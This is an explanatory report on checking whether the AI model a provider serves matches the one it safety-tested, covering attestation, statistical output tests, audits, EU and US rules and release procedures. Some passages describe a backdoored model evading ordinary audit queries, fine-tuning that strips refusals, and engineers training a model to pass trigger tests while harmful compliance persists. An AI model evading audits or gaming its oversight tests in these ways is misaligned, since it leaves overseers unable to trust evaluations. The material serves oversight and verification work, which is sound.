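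Attestation covers only the measured area, so it can't rule out, for example, a router outside that area that sends some requests to another model. The signed data can also omit relevant information. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses hardware to certify that an answer passed through a named open-source safeguard, but in its version for chat agents, the signed data omit the user's question. A reader can confirm that the safeguard was running, but not what the agent was replying to.

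Cost used to be a strong objection to running models in a sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B this way on ordinary processors, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Much of the difference came from the slower processors, since the same work outside the sealed environment cost $2.61. Some newer graphics chips can run in a sealed mode. *From Models to Services* reports that this adds less than 7% overhead for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Signing can also add little overhead. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the system hashes the weights once at startup, and the chip attests once to a key that the system then uses to sign every answer.

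The engineering is still hard. Ristea and Mavroudis say that AI services don't yet have the systems needed to manage the keys. And a customer can't impose attestation on a provider that doesn't offer it.

Schnabl and colleagues also let the sealed environment compress a model and publish a record linking the hashes of the two versions. They suggest that people could then accept a test of the compressed model as an approximate test of the full one. In Kaya's experiments, however, some 4-bit copies behaved measurably differently from their originals. The record proves which model the copy was made from, but someone still has to compare how the two behave.

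Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation used particular weights without revealing them or relying on special hardware. Schnabl and colleagues say one such method is orders of magnitude slower than their own.

### Comparing outputs

Customers who get no help from the provider can still study the system's answers. They have some reason to, because a provider can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one customers pay for, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out.

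*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies a standard statistical test to this problem. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the API, using the same prompts and settings. The test estimates how often two sets would differ this much by chance if they came from the same model. The reference can be a downloaded copy if the model is open, or answers the tester saved earlier if it is closed.

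*DiFR* (2025) describes checks for a tester who has the weights, in which the provider and the tester use the same random seed. Fixing the seed leaves almost no variation in the model's output, so a different answer is much stronger evidence of a different system.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes to a model using only the API's ordinary output. The method finds prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely. A slight change to the model can then make one of the words appear much more often. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones. Some APIs also report the probability of each word, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could use these probabilities to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

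Such sensitive tests can detect that something changed, but they don't measure whether the change is dangerous. To find that out, a tester has to ask relevant questions. In the example with the changed prompt, the usual formula shows that a tester needs about 110 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60.2% to 41.4%. This assumes that the questions are about contested topics, and a tester who asked only about mathematics might never notice the fall.

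Even if the test finds no difference, the systems may still differ on prompts that the tester didn't try. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Trust from afar*, a model with a backdoor passed every ordinary set of challenges, but a single query exposed it once the challenges were designed to look for the trigger. The paper also concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out that a provider is switching models during an audit. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the test traffic as normal use and keeping some of the prompts secret. The secret prompts could reveal a change even if the provider had tuned its system to the public ones.

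Customers may not have permission to test the system. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses.

### What a model's name guarantees

Some providers offer labels meant to identify the system. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" for the configuration that handled a request. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints under six model names, sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account each time. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints. The most common made up only 18.8% of the total, so two responses picked at random would share a fingerprint less than a fifth of the time.

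OpenAI's fingerprint can't be used to identify a tested system. A new fingerprint is also only weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the label covers, and the hardware might be all that changed.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a clearer promise that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that an updated version gets a new ID. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 says its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless otherwise stated. A customer who trusts these statements can therefore connect the published results to the ID "claude-opus-5". But Anthropic also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. For Fable, whose protection against hacking depends heavily on classifiers, this exception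 covers much of what a safety tester would want to keep fixed.

Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 can also mislead evaluators. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who didn't read the log could have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

An experiment from June 2026 suggests that the route to a model can greatly affect how often it complies with harmful requests. A tester sent 100 such requests to "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. According to a panel of eleven AI graders, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The tester later compared two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version, and still found a large gap. When the tester sent the requests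 through a single route twice, the compliance rates were about equal.

The experiment covered one model name, one forwarding service and 100 prompts, with a system prompt designed to push the model towards helping. The tester took one answer per prompt in each main run, and 36 of the 100 outcomes changed when the OpenRouter run was repeated, though the total stayed at 57. The tester also couldn't see what OpenRouter passed on, so the cause could have been different weights, a hidden prompt or other settings. The experiment shows that safety behaviour can differ greatly under the same model name, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

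### Two audits of public documentation

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 scorecard examines what customers can verify from public information. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve models through their own platforms. One rater scored them using documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access, and saved the evidence for each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies again. The nine model companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

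None of the nine let an outsider trace an API response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which dated version OpenAI tested.

Anthropic was the only company to name a tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released snapshot, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means some results don't describe the model customers use.

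The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and request the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

Another rater might have given different total scores. The finding that none of the nine companies could link a response to an evaluation is more robust, because a single counterexample would disprove it, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero.

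A separate audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met its full standard for a chain of custody, which requires a versioned record of what the provider tested, a version label visible through the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit earlier claims. The two audits probably cover many of the same companies, so together they are weaker evidence than 22 separate failures would be.

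The ICML audit also ran four small probes of live systems:

- The first looked at answers that redirect the user for safety reasons without refusing.
- Another compared different services offering DeepSeek V3.
- A third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated prompts under fixed settings for 30 days.

Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The difference between languages doesn't suggest a late change, since an unchanged model can be safer in one language than in another. The differences between services and over time are more suspicious, but the auditors couldn't trace them to particular causes. A change to the weights, the prompt or the filter could look the same from outside.

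### What the company may know

These audits measure what companies publish, and Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. A company may keep a complete record that it doesn't share. Its staff can make much better checks than its customers can:

| Question | What the company can do | What an outsider can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the tested weights? | Hash the file that the servers loaded | Read the model name that the API returns |
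| Is this the tested system prompt? | Compare the full text reaching the model with the approved text | Read the published prompt, if there is one |
| Are these the tested classifiers? | Look up their versions in the release records | Send requests and see what gets blocked |
| Has the behaviour changed? | Run both versions on the same prompts | Compare new answers with saved ones, if the terms allow it |

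But a company doesn't always know what it is running, as happened with xAI's July update and Anthropic's 2025 routing fault.

### Why companies disclose so little

Publishing a system prompt may help competitors copy the product or help attackers look for gaps in its rules. Publishing a hash of the prompt instead can reduce this problem, because the hash commits the company to a text without revealing it. If the prompt is short, outsiders could hash their guesses until one matched, so the company should add a long random number to the prompt before hashing and share that number only with an auditor.

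A customer can also confirm that a test result belongs to the running model without seeing its weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, describes a design in which an open-source server inside a sealed environment reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. A certificate links that hash to a test result, such as a score for resisting prompt injection.

Companies could also object that attackers would use a public record of every classifier update to decide when to try their old jailbreaks again. This is a reasonable argument for delaying some entries or showing them to an auditor first, but not for keeping no record.

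Constant operational change is harder to handle. A large service may run trials on some users, follow different rules in different countries and move traffic between several kinds of hardware, all on the same day. If every small update produces a new code, customers will soon ignore the codes. The company could give the weights, prompts and safeguards one code and the hardware and traffic settings another. It would still have to watch the second code, because traffic settings can cause faults too, as they did at Anthropic.

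Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing or retesting changes. They expect companies to resist because of compliance costs, exposure to audits and lost flexibility. But they point out that some disclosure is clearly feasible, because one of the seven hosts, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision of the models it hosts, though the other six do not.

### Disclosure that would settle the question

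A company could let outsiders check most of this without publishing its secrets. Its safety report would give an identifying code for the exact configuration used for each result. Each API response would include a signed code for the configuration that produced it, including any fallback model. A dated public log would list the configurations and show which parts had changed. An outside auditor would check the codes against the actual prompts, classifiers and weights.

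For most products, the company's signature and an occasional audit would probably be enough, because a false entry would leave evidence. Hardware attestation makes more sense for models that could help someone build a weapon, because regulators may not want to rely on the company's word for those.

In the dispute over OpenAI's checkpoints, hashes would have confirmed that the tested and released weights were different files, but only a published comparison of the two models' answers to the same prompts could have shown whether they were "nearly identical" in behaviour.

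## Which changes require new testing under laws and company policies

Most laws and company policies require new tests only when a change crosses a threshold, such as being a "substantial" modification or producing a "significantly more capable" model. They leave the company to decide whether a change has crossed it. The thresholds use different criteria, so the same update may need a full assessment under one rule and nothing under another.

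### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in a medical device. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

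Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, a provider whose modified system needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. EU law is therefore close to the view that earlier test results still apply when someone has assessed the change.

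Changes that the provider planned in advance are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that keeps learning in service is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the change control plans that US regulators approve for medical devices, but often no outside body gives approval, because the provider carries out the assessment itself for recruitment, education and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broader one means fewer later changes count as substantial.

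Schnurr's example of a retailer shows how unclear the boundary is. The retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves four smaller changes open:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
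- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

The third change alters no code or training data, but it may alter who gets an interview.

Assessing one system at a time can also miss the effects of a change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a risk score from one vendor's system to set the alarm thresholds in another vendor's. The first vendor recalibrates its score to make it more accurate for elderly patients, under a plan that its assessment covered, so the update is probably exempt. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its own tests, and it may become worse at detecting deteriorating patients even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

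A customer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and must arrange the new assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before a cut-off date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to put off improvements, or to describe them as insignificant.

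Providers also have little official guidance on which changes count as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. By October, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### The one-third rule for modified models

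General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026. The AI Act doesn't specify what kind of modification creates a new model (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025), so the Commission proposed a test. According to its *General FAQ*, a business that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the business has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

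The Commission measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold for modifying it is 10²⁵ FLOP. A business that fine-tuned it for two weeks on a thousand chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues found that far smaller fine-tuning runs can remove a model's refusals.

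The threshold determines who has a provider's duties and was not meant to measure danger. The Commission set it high so that businesses could adapt models without taking on those duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Providers of the most advanced models have to keep assessing risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

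### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

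The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer could do so. If the cause is a deliberate change, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it puts the changed model on the market. This comes closer than the other rules compared here to requiring new tests before release.

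Someone still has to decide what "materially" means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might apply the Code. The company runs a full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. It checks for such changes by running lighter tests after each phase of later training and before giving the model new tools.

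The company must also reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the reassessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

The "similarly safe" category lets a company rely on tests of a different model. The company must know the reference model well and have good grounds for considering its risks acceptable, normally a full assessment. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

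- It creates no materially new ways for serious harm to happen.
- On lightweight benchmarks of the relevant capabilities, it scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin.
- It has no known differences that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies is also exempt from outside evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the Code requires independent external evaluators for other models, unless the company cannot secure any after reasonable efforts.

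A compressed build would usually qualify easily, because compression tends to lower benchmark scores or leave them unchanged. But capability benchmarks don't measure when a model refuses requests. One of Kaya's 4-bit copies produced harmful content more often than the original model. That model is far too small to fall under the Code, but a large model could have the same problem. The third condition would exclude such a copy only if the company already knew about the difference.

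The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr explains that it is unclear whether this exemption covers A/B tests of general-purpose models, in which companies try new versions on their users. If such a test counts as putting the model on the market, the company would have to finish any required assessment before the test began.

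### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

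SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own threshold for when a modification requires a report and judges whether a change meets it. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it makes this decision.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, including any threshold it wrote there. But a vague framework is harder to break, so the penalty also gives companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds.

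SB 53 requires a report but not new tests. If a company's framework doesn't call for a new assessment after a modification, the company could probably comply by summarizing the old one. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would be wise to state which version it assessed.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is like California's law in requiring a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law.

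### The companies' own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that the existing safeguards report doesn't address. One example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Another is an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase only by testing, so this rule works only if the company also tests updates it expects to be minor.

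Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced these thresholds with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the new model affects the report's analysis.

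Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In May 2024 the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

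Two weeks of fine-tuning would normally have fallen below the old numerical thresholds. The newer wording is better because it lets a company react to a short training run that has large effects. But staff now have to judge what is "significant" or "material", possibly a few days before launch, and outsiders can't easily show that a judgment was wrong.

All three companies require new testing mainly when a change makes a model more capable, but many of the failures that late changes have caused didn't come from gains in capability. The problem with the GPT-4o update was sycophancy, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without teaching it anything dangerous. OpenAI's framework covers some of these cases because it can also require a new review when a change means the report on safeguards no longer applies.

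Companies often test more than their frameworks require, as OpenAI did with the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but they could drop these extra tests without breaking their policies.

### Three changes under each rule

Suppose a company changes a model that is already on sale. It rewrites the system prompt, compresses the weights to four bits, and fine-tunes the model for two weeks to make its answers warmer. Taken separately, these changes would probably have the following consequences:

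| Rule | New system prompt | Compressed build | Two weeks of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Unclear unless planned in advance | Unclear unless planned in advance | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| EU one-third rule, for modifying another company's model | No new duties | No new duties | No new duties unless the run is enormous |
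| EU Code of Practice | New assessment if the prompt materially changes the risks | Probably none, if the build is "similarly safe" | New assessment if the risks change materially |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Probably no report | Depends on the company's framework | Depends on the company's framework |
| OpenAI | Review if earlier reports no longer apply | Review if capability rises unexpectedly | Review if capability rises unexpectedly or earlier reports no longer apply |
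| Anthropic | Probably nothing before the next risk report | Probably nothing before the next risk report | New analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" |
| Google DeepMind | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | New assessment if capabilities or performance rise materially |

The system prompt is the hardest case for these rules. The claude.ai prompt sharply reduced Fable 5.1's bad replies, but no rule in the table would clearly require Anthropic to repeat its safety tests if it deleted the prompt. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's guidelines list revised system prompts among the changes that may affect a high-risk system, but only prompts that "unlock new capabilities". California and New York regulate frontier models, and a prompt is arguably not part of the model. The Code of Practice also covers models rather than AI systems, though its signatories agree to consider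 the software around a model as far as they can foresee it.

When a model is compressed, it's often unclear whether anyone has to act. Quantization involves little or no training, so a hosting company can compress an open model without approaching the one-third threshold. The host therefore doesn't become the provider of a new model, and the original developer hasn't changed anything. The general-purpose rules may not require anyone to check whether the compressed copy refuses fewer harmful requests.

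Whether fine-tuning requires new testing depends on what the company measures. Tests might show that the model has no more dangerous knowledge after the two weeks but refuses requests much less often. From the first result, the company could reasonably conclude that the model isn't "significantly more capable". Under the Code, a material change in the model's tendencies could require a new assessment, while the triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind might never apply.

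In every row, the company first decides whether a change requires new testing. European authorities and the states' attorneys general can challenge that decision later, but only if they learn about the change.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing words like "material" and "substantial" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger requires the provider to fully re-evaluate a model when a change shifts its scores on a set of benchmarks beyond a fixed limit, significantly alters its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a new dangerous capability. This trigger would detect a model that had stopped refusing even if its capabilities hadn't changed, which the companies' own rules can miss.

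Under a drift trigger, the provider has to update its documentation when the model's general behaviour changes too much. To measure the change, the provider might send a large set of prompts to the old and new versions and convert the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The trigger applies if the overall pattern of these numbers shifts beyond a calibrated limit. The provider could also measure how often the model follows a required output format.

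A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt or a classifier. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period, even if it does not affect the system's behaviour.

This proposal is clearer about what the three changes require. Rewriting the system prompt always requires a disclosure, and also a full re-evaluation if refusals shift enough. Fine-tuning requires a re-evaluation or new documentation if the measurements cross a limit. The provider has to run at least a short test after every such change to know whether the measurements have crossed it.

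However, Abraham and Bucknall class quantization as a change to the model, so the component trigger, which covers only the parts around the model, does not apply to the compressed build. Read literally, the proposal would require a provider to disclose a reworded prompt but not a 4-bit build that stayed within the first two limits. Extending the component trigger to the weights and their precision would close this gap.

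Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much. Regulators would still have to decide both, but they could do so publicly and before any particular launch.

The main objection, which Abraham and Bucknall raise, is that companies may optimize for the trigger tests. They call this a Goodhart effect, after the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. This can happen without cheating. Suppose fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals and sets off the capability trigger. Engineers could then train the model on prompts like those in the test until its scores recover and the trigger no longer applies. The model may still comply with harmful requests that don't resemble the test prompts.

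A company could also split one large change into several updates that each stay under the limit, unless the rule compares every version with the last fully evaluated one.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use prompts that the company hasn't seen. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Secret prompts also make the rule harder to follow, since a company can't check in advance whether an update will trigger a re-evaluation. One compromise would be to base the legal duty on a public set of prompts and use the secret set to check the public one. If testing with the secret prompts showed a large shift that didn't appear with the public ones, the regulator would replace the public set.

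Most providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

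## A release procedure that controls late changes

Because laws mostly leave it to the company to decide when a change needs new tests, the company needs a fixed way of deciding. It could follow these eight steps for every launch:

1. Freeze the launch candidate on a set date. After that, nobody changes any part of it, including the system prompt and classifiers, without a written request.
2. Record every component in a signed configuration record.
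3. Test that configuration through the servers and interfaces that customers will use.
4. Just before launch, compare what is on every server with the record.
5. Get approval from someone who can stop the launch and isn't responsible for meeting the launch date.
6. Release the system to a small share of users, then to larger shares.
7. Watch measures chosen before the launch.
8. Roll back if any measure reaches a limit that the company set in advance.

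A freeze doesn't rule out changes. If the company accepts a request, it has a new launch candidate, which it must record and test.

The record should include the versions of the tests. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after launching GPT-6 Astra and then published Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log for its Astra report. Without those results, a difference between Astra and a later model might have come from changes in the tests. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's software for running models, also describes checks for missing results and invalid measurements, which a hurried team could mistake for passes.

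The person who approves the launch needs information and time as well as a veto. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) regard human oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Someone who receives the test results an hour before launch has the authority to stop it, but not enough information or time.

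For each measure, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating how often the signal updates, what threshold marks a problem, what the response is, how soon it must happen and who is responsible.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

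Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the code on its eight servers a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

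On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg, so the server kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, which cost Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

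Knight had installed the code in stages, but this gave no useful warning because the exchange's programme didn't start until August 1. Until then, the installed code had no real orders from the programme to process. A staged release provides evidence only if people are using the part that changed. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Comparing a content hash from each of the eight servers would have been enough.

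Knight also had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 AM, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short.

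Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but orders carrying the reused flag continued to arrive, so those servers started running Power Peg too. An AI company could make a similar mistake by restoring a model's old weights but keeping the new system prompt, a combination that nobody might have tested. It should restore the whole recorded configuration and practise doing so before launch.

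### CrowdStrike's fast channel

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had a careful release process but didn't apply it to every kind of update. It tested new versions of its Falcon program automatically and manually, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. It checked these files with an automatic validator, but then sent them to customers without a staged release. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes them as configuration data and "not code".

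At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Files of this type could set conditions on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file accepted any value for the last input, so the program never read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value for that input. On July 19, a new file required a specific value. The validator also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

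CrowdStrike said it released the file because it had tested the file type in March, it trusted the validator, and earlier files had worked. There had been four earlier files, and none had used the input that caused the crash. Even if the four had been a random sample, their success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, the number of computers online was back to about 99% of normal. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Machines crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so an hour-long first stage would probably have revealed the problem.

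CrowdStrike has since started testing every new file and releasing it in stages, with a waiting period after each stage. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

Changes to system prompts and classifiers can also bypass an AI company's release process, because staff can make them quickly without changing the model. After its coding tool got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each affected model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It also promised waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model less intelligent. More of its staff will use the public build, since many had been using a version meant for testing new features.

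### Two requests five days before launch

Suppose a company has frozen a new version of its medical chatbot, which it plans to launch on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, the product team asks for two changes. Trial users have complained that the chatbot buries urgent advice, such as calling an ambulance, under long explanations. A new system prompt would tell it to put urgent advice first and keep its answers short. The team also wants to use a 4-bit build, which would cut running costs by a third. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

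That afternoon, a reviewer does a change impact analysis:

| Safety claim | Could the prompt affect it? | Could the 4-bit build affect it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Rerun all 3,000 automated tests |
| It withstands jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Rerun known jailbreaks, then have people attack it for two days |
| It responds well to users who mention self-harm | Yes, because answers will be shorter | Yes | Rerun the tests and have clinicians read a sample |
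| It lacks dangerous biological knowledge | No, because the test used no system prompt | Possibly | Rerun the test if the build goes ahead |
| A classifier blocks dangerous requests | No, because it reads only users' messages | No | Keep the old result |

Before any tests run, the company sets a limit: it must be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of harmful requests have gone from a safe answer to an unsafe one. It tests the two changes separately and together overnight:

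| Configuration | Answers that became unsafe, out of 3,000 | 95% upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, original weights | 5 | 0.35% | Yes |
| Old prompt, 4-bit build | 6 | 0.39% | Yes |
| New prompt, 4-bit build | 27 | 1.24% | No |

Either change would be acceptable alone, but the company can't release both. On Thursday, the head of release rejects the 4-bit build because it only saves money and can wait. She could launch the frozen version on time, but it has a known fault in how it gives urgent advice, so she delays the launch to test the new prompt fully.

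Red teamers and clinicians work on Friday and the following Monday and find nothing serious. On Tuesday, engineers record the new configuration, check every server against it and find one group still using the old prompt. They correct it, and she approves the release. The first users get the new version on Wednesday, two days late. If the new prompt had only made the chatbot friendlier, she should have launched on Monday without it.

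### How large each stage should be

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-meant additions to prompts improved some results and worsened others. It suggests trying a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. The company in the example starts more cautiously. Its chatbot has a million conversations a day, and the new version handles 1% of them for one day (10,000 conversations), then 10% for two days (200,000 conversations).

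The first stage can reveal fairly common faults. Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of conversations, so the company expects about ten failures in the first day's 10,000 conversations, and it decides to roll back if it sees 20. The chance of reaching that limit is about 0.3% if the failure rate is unchanged, 53% if it has doubled, and 98% if it has tripled. These figures assume that the company detects every failure.

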